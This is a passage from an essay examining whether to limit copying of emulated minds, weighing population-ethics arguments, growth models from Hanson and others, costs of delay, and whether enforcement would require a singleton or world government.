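If *a* is zero, extra copies produce nothing and the best income is 2.72, as before. The best income falls to 1.65 if *a* is one half, and to about 1.105 if *a* is 0.9. In that last case, free competition that pushed income down to 1.1 would be almost exactly right.

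This seems to me the best version of the argument from numbers, because *a* might well be high in an economy of emulations. Copies could build the computers they run on, so only land, energy and raw materials would be scarce. But the argument would weaken as those resources ran short, which is also when Shulman and Bostrom expect wages to fall towards the cost of running a digital mind.

Suppose that *a* is one half and that output is 100 times the square root of *N*, so that 100 copies produce 1,000 units. Total welfare is highest, at 1,839, with about 3,679 copies. If the copies share output equally and nobody limits their number, the population grows to about 8,264, each copy has an income of 1.1, and total welfare is 788. This is still less than half the maximum, but a limit now has to allow more than about 540 copies to do better than no limit.

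This result depends heavily on equal sharing. In an ordinary market, copies would earn only their marginal product, and the owners of land and hardware would keep the other half of output. Copying would stop when wages fell to 1.1, at about 2,066 copies. That is fewer than the total view recommends, so there would not be too many copies by that standard. But their total welfare would be only 197, and a few rich owners would add little to it.

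Dividing the owners' half equally among these 2,066 copies would double their incomes and raise their total welfare to 1,629. But without a limit, the higher income would make further copies worth creating until there were 8,264, each with an income of 1.1 again. On these assumptions, the best policy under the total view would be to tax the owners and limit the number of copies, though the limit would be higher than the number the market would have produced by itself.

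The model also assumes that every copy is equally productive and equally good at turning income into welfare. It covers a single period, so it leaves out any growth that a limit might delay. I would not use any of its numbers to guide policy, but it shows what a defender of the total view has to know before opposing a limit.

### Are a thousand copies a thousand lives?

All these totals count each copy separately. That is harder to justify if the copies are nearly the same.

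The physicist Adrian Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines terminally ill 21-year-olds whose brains are intact. We can scan them and let them live on as emulations. We could run the life of one of them, Alice, many times, or give that number of different people one life each. The emulations are completely isolated from the outside world, and each run of Alice's life is identical, including its random events.

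One view is that each run of Alice's life has the same value, so we should choose whatever costs least, which would probably be repeating Alice. Kent considers two alternatives, replication futility, according to which repeating her life adds nothing, and replication inferiority, according to which it may add something, but less than the life of a new person. He finds it hard to escape the intuition that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people.

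Kent argues that if an identical second run is worth nothing, a run in which one pixel of Alice's vision briefly changes shade can hardly be worth a whole extra life. He worries that a future AI trying to maximise the number of emulated lives may find the life that takes the fewest resources to run and repeat it everywhere, unless we tell it that variety counts. But telling it that would require a measure of how similar two lives are, and some existing people might then be worth less because they resemble their neighbours.

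Hanson's copies would differ more than Kent's Alices. Two copies of a lawyer who work for different clients spend their days differently, and after a few years they might have different friends and opinions. The discount would apply mainly to spurs, such as a thousand that an employer started from the same file to answer similar letters. The discount could change the ranking in the fixed-stock example. If the 909 copies were so alike that each counted for half, their total would fall from 87 to 43, slightly below the 46 that 10 different people would have under the severe limit.

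I doubt that we should discount the copies' own welfare in this way, because the same reasoning would apply to pain. If an employer tortured a thousand identical copies, it would be strange to say that torturing the last 999 made things no worse. Someone who finds a world of Alices dull may instead value variety for its own sake. That is reasonable, but variety is a different good from the copies' welfare, and it could count against mass copying without making any copy's life less important.

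Counting runs of a mind is puzzling even without separate copies. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Yudkowsky asks whether an upload on three processors in exact synchrony is three people or one, and whether making a flat processor twice as thick doubles the person. He says he doesn't know. He also suggests that if the universe is large enough for every possible person to exist somewhere, refusing to create someone here deprives nobody of existence, so we should prefer fewer people with better lives. A commenter objects that if every possible mind exists anyway and that is all that matters, nothing we do can matter.

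### When some of the lives are bad

So far every copy in the examples has had the same welfare, but a real population would include some unlucky ones. When most lives are only just above neutral, it takes few bad ones to cancel their value.

Suppose a miserable copy has a welfare of −2. In the fixed-stock example, total welfare under free competition would fall below zero if 42 of the 909 copies were miserable. With a limit of 368 copies, 123 would have to be miserable. Some people think suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. If it counts ten times as much, 5 miserable copies would be enough under free competition and 18 under the limit.

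On the total view, enough modest lives can make up for any amount of misery. Karnofsky's dialogue gives an extreme version, the "very repugnant conclusion", which says that a world of 10^18 flourishing people is worse than one with 10^18 people in horrible suffering if the second also contains enough people whose lives are mediocre but worth living. The side of Karnofsky that defends the total view accepts this because he thinks every alternative is at least as strange.

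Ajantaival (2022) does not accept that a larger population of modest lives makes the world better. He defends "minimalist" views, on which good lives cannot offset separate bad ones. *The weight of suffering* (2022), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, sets out an argument for a similar result from weaker assumptions. One premise is that adding happy lives makes the world worse if enough lives not worth living come with them. Together with some other principles, this implies that suffering can be so deep that no amount of happiness can compensate for it.

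If the copies' suffering is this deep, the number of happy copies no longer helps the case for copying. Suppose that one copy in a hundred is miserable under every policy. Free competition would produce about nine miserable copies, the limit of 368 about four, and the limit of 10 probably none. The limit of 10, which had the lowest total in the table, is now the best of the four policies, though making no copies would be at least as good.

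An opponent of limits could reply that the right to stop would prevent most of these bad lives without restricting the number of copies. The right would help with lasting misery if copies were really free to use it, but it would do less for a copy whose worst hour came before it could stop.

### Minds built to be happy

If the aim is to maximize total welfare, there is no obvious reason to spend the resources on workers. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could build "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more welfare from the same resources than humans do.

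Human pleasures fade with repetition, and many of them depend on hunger or on having higher status than somebody else. Shulman and Bostrom explain this by evolution, which shaped our feelings to promote reproduction rather than happiness. Our worst pains may also be stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many. Designed minds need not share these features. They could also be whatever size produced the most welfare from the resources used, which would probably not be human size. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, a great many tiny minds would be best, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would be.

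Shulman and Bostrom compare designed minds with biological humans, but much of what they say about human psychology applies to emulations too, since emulations would inherit it. Suppose a designed mind got ten times as much welfare as a lawyer from any given income. The best use of the 1,000 units would then produce 3,679 units of welfare, compared with 368 for the lawyers and 87 under free competition. Competition would not lead to this use, because employers pay for work, and a very happy mind that does no work earns nothing. Someone who wanted the greatest total welfare would have to fund such minds from gifts or taxes, and might have to prevent copies that work from outbidding them for hardware.

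Many people will see this as a further reason to reject the total view. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise for people who are unsure. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99 per cent of resources and humans kept 0.01 per cent, the outcome would be about 99.99 per cent as good as possible on the total view. Because the economy would be so rich, ordinary humans might also find this outcome more than 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything.

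The argument from numbers is related to a recent argument that sufficiently sophisticated AIs should have legal freedoms, even if humans gradually lose most of their influence as a result. Supporters of these freedoms argue that what matters is the kind of mind something has, not what it is made of. Many landowning aristocrats stayed prosperous after losing their dominance during the Industrial Revolution, and humans might do the same.

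Like the total view, this argument counts the newcomers' interests alongside our own, but it relies more on the quality of their minds than on their number. Its supporters want whatever mix of freedoms and restrictions does the most for humans and AIs together. Critics reply that AIs who had to work for a living would probably earn only subsistence wages unless the law intervened, in which case freedom alone would not protect them from the competition Hanson describes.

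## How much growth would limits on copying cost?

A copy limit that looks sensible in any single year could still greatly reduce output over a century. A copy that earns more than it costs to run leaves a surplus, which investors can spend on more copies and factories. A law that prevents the first copy therefore also prevents the later copies and factories its surplus would have funded.

### Labour that factories can make

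Today a country can turn its output into machines quickly, but raising and training a worker takes about twenty years. As each worker gets more machines, the next machine adds less output. Suppose output is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of machines and the number of workers. Doubling only the machines then raises output by 41 per cent, while doubling the workers too doubles output. If factories could build the hardware that runs emulations, investors could double both machines and workers.

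In an invented example, the hardware for one copy costs $10,000, and the copy earns $30,000 a year more than it costs to run. If investors put the whole surplus into more hardware, the number of copies grows by 300 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and doubles every (ln 2) / 3 = 0.23 years. Growing a millionfold then takes ln(1,000,000) / 3 = 4.6 years. If a copy limit held growth to 10 per cent a year, the same increase would take ln(1,000,000) / 0.1 = 138 years.

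This exaggerates what copying could do, because the copies would also need power stations, buildings and the machinery that makes their chips. If each copy needed another $50,000 of such capital, the same $30,000 would be a return of only 50 per cent a year.

| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying, hardware only | 300% | 2.8 months | 4.6 years |
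| Free copying, with other capital | 50% | 17 months | 28 years |
| Copy limit | 10% | 6.9 years | 138 years |

The surplus would also shrink as competition among the copies lowered their pay. If the surplus fell to $1,000 a year on $10,000 of hardware, growth would be 10 per cent with or without the limit.

### How fast could an economy of copies grow?

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts copying into a standard growth model. Before machines can replace workers, the economy's steady growth rate is

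*g* = (*a* + *αn* + *γp*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*),

where *a* is the growth rate of general technology, *n* is the growth rate of the labour force and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The shares *α*, *β* and *γ* measure how much output depends on labour, ordinary capital and computers. Hanson sets *a* at 1 per cent and *n* at 1.5 per cent, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years, so *p* is about 35 per cent. With shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years.

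Once a computer can do a worker's job, employers can buy labour at the price of computers. Labour's share is then added to the computer share, which rises from 0.02 to 0.27, and the term for the labour force drops out. Growth rises to 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If some jobs remain open only to humans, so that the labour share falls to 0.05 instead of zero, output doubles every 27 months.

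The same formula gives a rough estimate of growth under a copy limit. If the law capped the growth of the labour force, including copies, at 10 per cent a year, output would grow by about 8.7 per cent a year and double roughly every eight years.

In Hanson's model, free copying would not be enough by itself. If computers stopped getting cheaper, growth with free copying would be 1 per cent divided by 0.23, which is 4.3 per cent again. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, so doubling the capital, computers and labour together raises output by only about 71 per cent. Copying therefore speeds growth mainly by amplifying technical progress. In the invented example, returns do not diminish, so reinvestment alone keeps growth going.

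Hanson chose diminishing returns to be cautious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI would bring increasing returns, since twice as many factories would make twice as many goods, and twice as many AIs would probably also find better ways to make them. But models with stronger feedback are very sensitive to small changes in their parameters. In a version where technology improves with production experience, Hanson finds that lowering labour's share from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and that at 0.24 there is no steady growth rate. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automation combined with investment can make output infinite in a finite time. Real output cannot become infinite, so such a model must leave out some constraint that eventually matters.

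In *The Age of Em*, Hanson arrives at a doubling time of a few weeks differently, from how long today's factories need to produce their own mass and from the historical trend in growth rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis, casts doubt on the factory estimate. It uses American records of what 398 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce all its capital if robots and computers did all the work by present methods. If every dollar were reinvested, output would double in about 1.2 years at current operating hours. Doubling would still take more than six months if every plant ran every hour of the year.

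A humanoid robot costing $30,000 would earn back its price in about six weeks, but the economy would grow much more slowly than that suggests because it would also have to build more steelworks, machine tools and warehouses. Hardware for emulations would face the same bottleneck. Resources could slow growth further. In the calculation with plants staffed around the clock, growth falls from 79 per cent a year to 17 per cent if all mining and drilling needs twenty times as much capital. The analysis assumes no technical improvement beyond automation, so it doesn't rule out an economy that doubles in weeks, but that would need much better factories than ours.

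Some economists expect far less growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti argue that "weak links" restrain growth, because when production needs many different tasks, the ones that improve slowly hold back the rest. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes their view, growth in their fastest scenario reaches only 13 per cent a year by 2040. If free copying produced growth of 13 per cent, a limit of 10 per cent would delay a millionfold expansion by about 32 years instead of 133.

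I think the argument from weak links is weaker for emulations than for AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix instantly while a human still has to decide which matrix to invert. An emulated mathematician could make that decision too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a tenfold acceleration is possible only if machines can do all the work, and emulations with good robot bodies could, by definition, do nearly all of it. The remaining weak links would be physical ones, such as energy and land, and any jobs in which customers insist on a human.

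### Copying or competition?

Hanson expects fast growth especially because factories could make labour as fast as they make other capital, but also because competition would be stronger and computers would matter more. Critics of restriction often defend competition and copying together, although a rule could restrict only one of them.

Even without rivals, a company that owned all the hardware and employed every emulation could reinvest its surplus and grow by 300 per cent a year, unless it held back output to keep prices high. If there were instead a thousand rival companies and a law that fixed the number of copies, competition might push the companies to use their workers better, but it could not increase the number of workers.

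Competition's contribution to growth depends largely on whether it makes firms innovate. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and competition by how thin profit margins were in each industry. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U. The peak was near the median industry, where profits after the cost of capital were about 5 per cent of sales.

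Their explanation is that competition encourages innovation in firms that are level with their rivals but discourages it in firms that are far behind. When two firms are level and competition keeps their profits low, each has a strong reason to innovate and pull ahead. But a firm that is far behind gains little by catching up if it would then face fierce competition. When competition is weak, more industries have firms that are level, so extra competition mostly increases innovation. When competition is already strong, more of the potential innovators are far behind, and extra competition discourages them from innovating.

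Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, so Aghion and colleagues checked their result using policy changes that had little to do with innovation, such as the Thatcher-era privatisations and the opening of the European single market. The curve had the same shape. It also appeared when they measured innovation by research spending, but the sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant. Later evidence is mixed. Hashmi (2013) repeated the test on American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation.

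We can't predict how emulations would innovate from the patents of old British firms, but those patents do undermine the assumption that more competition always means more progress. Hanson forecasts larger firms with lower mark-ups than today's, which on this measure means stronger competition, so his economy could well be past the point where competition produces the most innovation.

A copy limit would leave competition between firms mostly intact but cut off the supply of new workers. This would reduce growth only a little if firms could profitably employ few additional workers, but a great deal during a boom. It could also slow innovation by reducing the number of researchers, unless copies who do research were exempt.

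A tax could reduce growth much less than a copy limit would. In the invented example, a 20 per cent tax on each copy's surplus would lower growth from 300 to 240 per cent a year if the government spent the money on consumption, and the economy would double in 3.5 months instead of 2.8. If the government invested the money in hardware, growth might not fall at all. A wage floor would work more like a copy limit, since employers would stop adding copies when the next one's work was worth less than the floor. Rules that protect established firms from new rivals would reduce competition without limiting copying.

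How much a copy limit would slow growth also depends on whether it covers the speed at which copies run. If the law limited only the number of copies, employers could run their existing copies faster and avoid much of the lost growth. But the extra hours of work would push down hourly pay, as extra copies would. A limit meant to protect wages would have to cover speed too, which would reduce growth further.

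### Rich economies and poor copies

In Hanson's model, output grows by 45 per cent a year while the number of machine workers grows by about 80 per cent. After six years, output is about 15 times larger and there are about 120 times as many workers, so each worker produces and earns an eighth as much as before. Humans who own a constant share of the capital would become 15 times richer in that time.

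The fall in the workers' income is less alarming than it looks. In this model, a worker's wage equals the cost of renting its hardware, so the wage halves every two years as that cost does. An emulation that spends almost everything on computing could therefore buy as much running time as before. It would be able to buy less only of things whose prices did not fall as fast, such as land or the services of humans.

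A limit could prevent even this fall, but growth would be much slower. On Hanson's figures, income per worker stays constant if the labour force, including copies, grows by about 7.4 per cent a year. Output then grows at the same rate and doubles every nine and a half years instead of every 18 months. As in the fixed-stock example, whether this is a good trade depends on how far above the neutral level the copies live.

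Some of the lost output would have been worthless, because competitors can cancel out one another's efforts. Suppose two companies in a lawsuit each hire one lawyer for $100,000. When copying lowers a lawyer's pay to $2,000, each company hires 100 copies for fear of facing a larger team. Their combined spending doubles from $200,000 to $400,000, as does measured legal output, though the verdict may be the same. Hanson himself expects shifting alliances among families of copies to cause high lobbying costs.

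Countries could waste effort in the same way by racing to invest. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers two equal economies that could each grow by 80 per cent a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output after two years. If both reinvest everything, they stay equal but both give up consumption.

It is hard to say how much of an emulation economy would consist of such contests. Better arguments sometimes produce fairer verdicts, and rivalry between manufacturers gives customers cheaper goods. A general copy limit would prevent useful work along with the wasteful, so a tax on lobbying or a cap on the size of legal teams would be a better remedy for these contests.

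### What does a delay cost?

If physical resources cap the economy's final size, slower growth may delay reaching that size without reducing it. In the invented example, the limit on copying delays the economy's millionfold growth by 133 years. Someone who cares about the total value of the future would need to compare that delay with how long the mature economy might last.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, compares the loss from delaying the settlement of space with the risk of an existential catastrophe. Each second of delay could prevent more than 10 trillion potential human lives, even if everyone stayed biological, and about 10^29 if minds ran on computers. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support. Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be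 worth a delay of over 10 million years.

At that exchange rate, a delay of 133 years is as bad as an extra catastrophe risk of about one in 7.5 million. A copy limit that made humanity even slightly safer would therefore be worth the lost growth. So would one that prevented free copying from making the mature economy one millionth worse, for instance through value erosion. By the same arithmetic, even a small increase in catastrophe risk would weigh heavily against a limit. Nor does this reasoning justify a permanent limit on the number of copies, which could keep the economy below its potential forever.

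Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting lives in the distant future almost as heavily as present ones. He allows for some discounting, but at 1 per cent a year, a future that arrives 133 years late is worth only about a quarter as much, so delay would matter a great deal.

Delay could also be dangerous. Suppose that each year humanity faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from causes that a richer economy would remove. Another 133 years of exposure would add about 1.3 percentage points of risk, which is about 100,000 times as bad as the delay alone. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth improves humanity's chances by shortening the period when it can build doomsday technology but is too poor to spend heavily on safety. On the other hand, an economy that grew a millionfold in under five years would leave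 governments little time to deal with any dangers it created. The effect of growth on risk therefore matters far more to the total than the delay does, but it is unclear whether growth would raise or lower that risk.

### The people who would have to wait

A person who dies during the delay gets nothing from the billions of years that follow. This matters most on person-affecting views. Even in 2003, Bostrom thought that someone with such a view should care about speed as well as safety, because fast progress might let people alive today survive to benefit from it.

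In a 2026 paper, Bostrom develops the point for superintelligent AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could defeat ageing and raise the average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. If the choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise the life expectancy of people alive today even with a 97 per cent chance that it killed everyone. If waiting makes the launch safer, a delay is often worthwhile, but usually one of less than ten years unless the risk is very high and falls slowly.

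The paper sets digital minds aside, and a copy limit might delay medicine less than the economy as a whole. At the present death rate, about 8 billion people would die during a delay of 133 years, roughly as many as are alive today. If a hundredfold larger economy were enough to cure ageing, the limit in the example would postpone the cure by about 44 years, and nearly 3 billion people would die in the meantime.

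These deaths count against the limit only if faster growth would have prevented them. If copying were unrestricted, most of the extra output might go into rivalry or the upkeep of more copies, and humans without shares might not be able to afford the cures. A government could also exempt medical researchers from the limit. If ten million extra copies were enough to find the cures, it could allow those and still restrict copying for other work, such as tax law.

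## Would enforcing limits require intolerable central control?

The more growth a copy limit costs the people who obey it, the more everyone else gains by breaking it. Critics conclude that a limit would fail without something close to a world government, and that a world government would be more dangerous than low wages. Their argument has four steps:

1. Each country or company gains by copying while the others abstain.
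2. Copies are quick to make and easy to hide.
3. A limit therefore has to cover nearly the whole world and reach into private computers.
4. An authority able to enforce it could also do much else, and perhaps nobody could ever remove it.

Bostrom accepts much of this and admits that a global regime might become oppressive and permanent. The dispute is mostly about how likely that is and whether a milder arrangement would be enough.

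### How soon would a holdout overtake the rest?

Suppose one region ignores the limit. It starts with a share *s* of the world economy and grows at a rate *g*, while the rest of the world grows at *r*, both compounded continuously. The region reaches half of the world economy after

*t* = ln((1 − *s*) / *s*) / (*g* − *r*) years.

If the region starts with 0.1 per cent of the economy, the logarithm is about 6.9. The table assumes that everyone who obeys the limit grows at 10 per cent a year.

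| Growth in the unrestricted region | Time to reach half of the world economy |
|---|---|
| 300% | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 17 years |
| 15% | 138 years |
| 13% | 230 years |

In the fastest case, even a region that started with 0.001 per cent of the world economy would reach half of it in about four years, so a limit covering the other 99.999 per cent would only delay that outcome. With a gap of 3 or 5 percentage points, the rest of the world could tolerate a few holdouts for generations.

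High estimates of growth strengthen both of the critics' objections, because a limit would sacrifice more growth and be harder to enforce. Low estimates weaken both. A critic who expects free copying to add only 3 percentage points to growth can't also claim that one small holdout would soon dominate the world.

Even growth of 300 per cent leaves some time to react. After one year the region has less than 2 per cent of the world economy, and after two years about a quarter. Throughout the first year, the rest of the world is more than fifty times as rich and could cut off the region's supply of chips or threaten it with force. The region would also have trouble growing twentyfold a year using only its own land and power stations. An enforcer would not need to catch small violations, but it would have to notice a large one within months and be willing to act.

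Bostrom suggests, though, that countries that expected to be overtaken would scale back their protective policies in advance, so a limit could collapse while the holdout was still small.

### Cheating at home

People inside a country with a limit would also be tempted to cheat, because they would gain the difference between what a copy earns and what it costs to run. In the invented legal profession, a limit of 1,000 lawyers keeps pay at $100,000, so anyone who secretly ran a willing copy for $2,000 would make a profit of $98,000 a year. With a limit of 625,000 lawyers, pay falls to $4,000 and the profit would be only $2,000. Moderate limits should therefore be much easier to enforce than severe ones.

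In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects that many people would want to run hidden emulations if each cost $10 a year and the market paid $100. He thinks they might be very hard to catch without "continually inspecting every physical object that might house a computer".

### What would inspectors have to look at?

Emulations are software, so enforcing limits on them requires finding out what computers are doing. A commenter on Overcoming Bias proposes a "sysop" that would have access to every computer in the world but otherwise leave people alone, and concedes that it would create a single point of failure. Another commenter doubts that such a system is possible even in principle.

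Watching a computation closely can slow it down and leak its secrets, since spies can sometimes steal an encryption key by measuring how a computer uses its memory. Rice's theorem also implies that no general method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. And some kinds of encryption let a computer process data without decrypting them, so an inspector might see only what looks like random data.

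Some enforcement would still be possible. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for emulations, but an imperfect one could catch most of them, much as virus scanners catch most viruses. An authority could also ban every program it had not approved, though it would then decide what software everyone may run. Computing on encrypted data is currently so slow that a copy hidden this way would probably earn less than its hardware cost.

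Counting hardware would be less intrusive than reading programs. A million hidden copies would use a lot of chips and electricity, so inspectors could watch chip factories and power lines. Inspectors would miss a few copies in a basement, but those copies would matter little unless they could buy more hardware unnoticed. This method would become less effective as hardware got cheaper. If computer prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumes in his growth model, hardware that costs $10 million today will cost about $10,000 in twenty years.

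Inspection could be much worse for the emulations themselves than a search of their homes. An inspector who opened an emulated lawyer's file might be able to read her memories, including everything her clients had told her in confidence. Comparing the file with a registered fingerprint would not be enough to show that she was a licensed copy, because a running mind changes from moment to moment.

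### Bostrom's remedy

The authority Bostrom has in mind is a singleton, which has one decision-making power at the top. Bostrom writes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling major features of its territory, such as taxation. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

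Bostrom wants a singleton, a single authority at the highest level, so that taxes and subsidies can prevent value erosion. In every society, laws and customs already affect who has descendants, and he proposes to adjust them deliberately.

If countries did this separately, selection would start again among them, and the gentler ones would shrink or give up their policies. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could be less productive without shrinking or giving up its policies.

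Bostrom also considers what might happen if nobody created a singleton and a war for resources broke out. Minds that keep their pastimes would not necessarily lose, because they could form alliances with minds that don't. If mind scanning let allies commit themselves permanently, some minds with pastimes might join the winning side and be safe forever. But the winning alliance would then enforce basic laws on all its members, making it a kind of singleton. Bostrom would rather create a singleton directly than reach one through a war.

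His examples of possible singletons include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a stable alliance of leading powers. Even a widely shared moral code could qualify if it provided for its own stability and enforcement. He thinks a singleton could be a minimal structure that hardly disturbed people's lives. It would not need to ban new ways of living, because it could intervene later if one turned dangerous.

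The shared code sounds much less alarming than a world state, and it would spread power among many people. But those people would still have to find and punish anyone who broke it. If a small group could hide and grow quickly, a code that relied on neighbours to notice violations would fail just as a weak government would.

### Could anyone remove a world government?

Caplan gives the best-known warning in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He observes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long, but argues that they could have. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and it softened after their deaths because their successors were unwilling to continue causing deaths on that scale.

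Caplan thinks the successors changed course largely because freer countries existed. Senior officials lost faith in their own system when they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, but it would then learn less and fall behind its rivals. In Econlib's *what the future* (2005), Caplan sums up the dilemma as "succession is the key to longevity". A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because its officials would have no better society to envy and no rival could overtake it.

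He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries never falls, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. These estimates imply that he gives a single world government at most about a 20 per cent chance of arising, since a higher chance would push the total above 5 per cent.

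If we take Caplan's figures at face value, moving from many countries to one raises the risk of lasting tyranny by about 25 percentage points. If lasting tyranny and complete value erosion would be equally bad, a world government that removed all risk of erosion would be worth creating only if that risk were above about 25 per cent. Caplan acknowledges in his chapter that the figures are guesses, and they do not describe a world of emulations. He later wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

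Emulation could increase the danger. Caplan worries about brain scans that expose secret doubters, drugs that make people docile and treatments that keep a dictator alive. An emulated dictator would not age, and he could test copies of an official for loyalty before promoting one. National dictators could also use these methods, with or without a copy limit, but a world government would have no outsiders to resist it.

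According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime that wanted its rule to last would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. This seems very hard for an ordinary dictator. But someone who captured a singleton would start with authority over the whole world and no foreign competitors. If the singleton had been enforcing a copy limit, its inspectors would also already have access to private computers.

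Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect us from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan agrees that a world government would begin democratically, but he thinks it might decay, and then nobody would live outside it. Bostrom also suggested that a technological breakthrough could let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan answers that modern communications would let the others catch up before that happened. That answer is less convincing for copying, because rivals might understand the technology and still refuse to use it. In the fastest case in the table, two years of refusal would let the holdout reach a quarter of the world economy.

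*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* agrees with Caplan that central control may be more dangerous than the problems it is meant to solve. It argues that empowering a global government, as Bostrom later proposed to defend against dangerous technologies, would probably raise existential risk overall.

### Exit and experiment

Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, opposes world government mainly because nobody could leave it. He wants people to be able to "vote with their feet", which is also why he supports free trade and largely open borders. A voter almost never changes the result of an election, but someone who moves to another country gets a different government. Competition for residents and investment also gives governments a reason to treat people well. A world government would largely remove these advantages, though Somin admits it might make moving between its regions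 easier.

He also argues that small yearly risks add up. If a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance that it does so within a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Somin gives this as 37 per cent, but that is the chance that it survives. The correct figure makes his case stronger. Emulations might strengthen it further, because if a government's officials ran at a thousand times human speed, a century of politics could take about five weeks.

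Hanson expects the world to try a stronger central government fairly soon and to regret it. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that such a government would promise more than it could deliver, and would inspire less loyalty than nations do because it would have no outside enemy to unite people. The lack of outside enemies might also let it preserve itself even if it did harm. He advises people who favour world government to improve how we run large organisations first, since a later, better attempt would be more likely to last.

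Hanson's advice is sensible if there is time to follow it. If emulations arrived before anyone knew how to run a decent world government, an advocate of limits would have to choose between a badly designed authority and several years of unrestricted copying. The advice is a good reason to work on institutions now, but it doesn't help with that choice.

### Could a few powers do it together?

Somin doubts that global problems require a global government. A handful of major powers can often solve them by agreement, because each is large enough to know that the agreement would collapse without it. He cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which greatly reduced ozone-damaging pollution, and the World Trade Organization, which has lowered trade barriers without taking much sovereignty from its members. He concedes that a world government might be the only answer to some grave danger.

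The comparison with pollution works only if copying produces modest growth. A country that emits 0.1 per cent of a pollutant causes about 0.1 per cent of the damage, so the major powers can ignore it. But a country with 0.1 per cent of the world economy that grew at 300 per cent a year would soon be a major power. An alliance would have to force such countries to comply, which would make it close to a singleton on Bostrom's definition. If the holdouts grew only 5 percentage points a year faster than the alliance, it could leave them alone for decades and respond with ordinary sanctions if one of them grew too large.

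Biotechnology offers an example of a narrower method. Another chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book discusses software that checks orders for synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences. The software runs in the background, so laboratories can work as usual. But a single company that refused to screen could supply every customer who wanted to avoid the check, so the chapter suggests licensing all suppliers or sending every order through an international clearinghouse. It also points out that if synthesis becomes cheap enough to outsource, work may move from scattered laboratories to a few large suppliers, which governments can supervise more easily.

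Emulations might become easier to supervise if large data centres could run them much more cheaply than home computers. A rule for data centres would then cover most copies without requiring anyone's home to be monitored. But if cheap home machines could run a mind nearly as well, supervising data centres would push the copying elsewhere.

States already enforce some bans on copying without becoming tyrannies. Many photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes, and forgers have not destroyed the currency. Governments have been much less successful at stopping people from copying music. The banknote ban is probably easier to enforce because forgers have to pass their notes to people who can check them. A hidden emulation would also have to sell its work to somebody, so a government could require customers to check that a worker had a licence. But it would be hard to tell whether a licensed lawyer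 had written a contract herself or had given the job to a secret copy.

### Would one rule stay one rule?

A singleton's constitution might genuinely restrict its authority to enforcing a copy limit. Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes as an optimist, makes inspection seem a minor burden by asking whether we would rather risk dying in a biological attack or have an international inspector search our freezer when evidence casts suspicion on us.

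But enforcing a copy limit takes more than occasional searches, because somebody has to decide which changes turn one mind into two, whether a copy that runs ten times as fast counts as ten, and which researchers deserve exemptions. These decisions would affect nearly every industry. They would also determine how many people of each kind existed, and therefore who won elections if every copy had a vote. Caplan makes a similar point about an imaginary world environmental agency, which would end up running much of its members' domestic policy because so much of the economy affects the environment.

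Somin thinks constitutional limits help but tend to weaken in crises, and he cites the growth of central power in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia. But in those countries the centre has gained power over a century or more without tyranny. A reader of Econlib argued that a planned world federation would be safer than one that emerged by accident, because it would have a written constitution and no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. Another reader asked what would stop its officials from ignoring the constitution when their subjects had nowhere to go.

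An agency that counted chips, published its records and depended on several governments for its police would be much less dangerous than one with its own army and access to every computer, but it would also be easier to evade. Whether it would be adequate depends largely on how fast a hidden economy of copies could grow.

### Could copying create a single power anyway?

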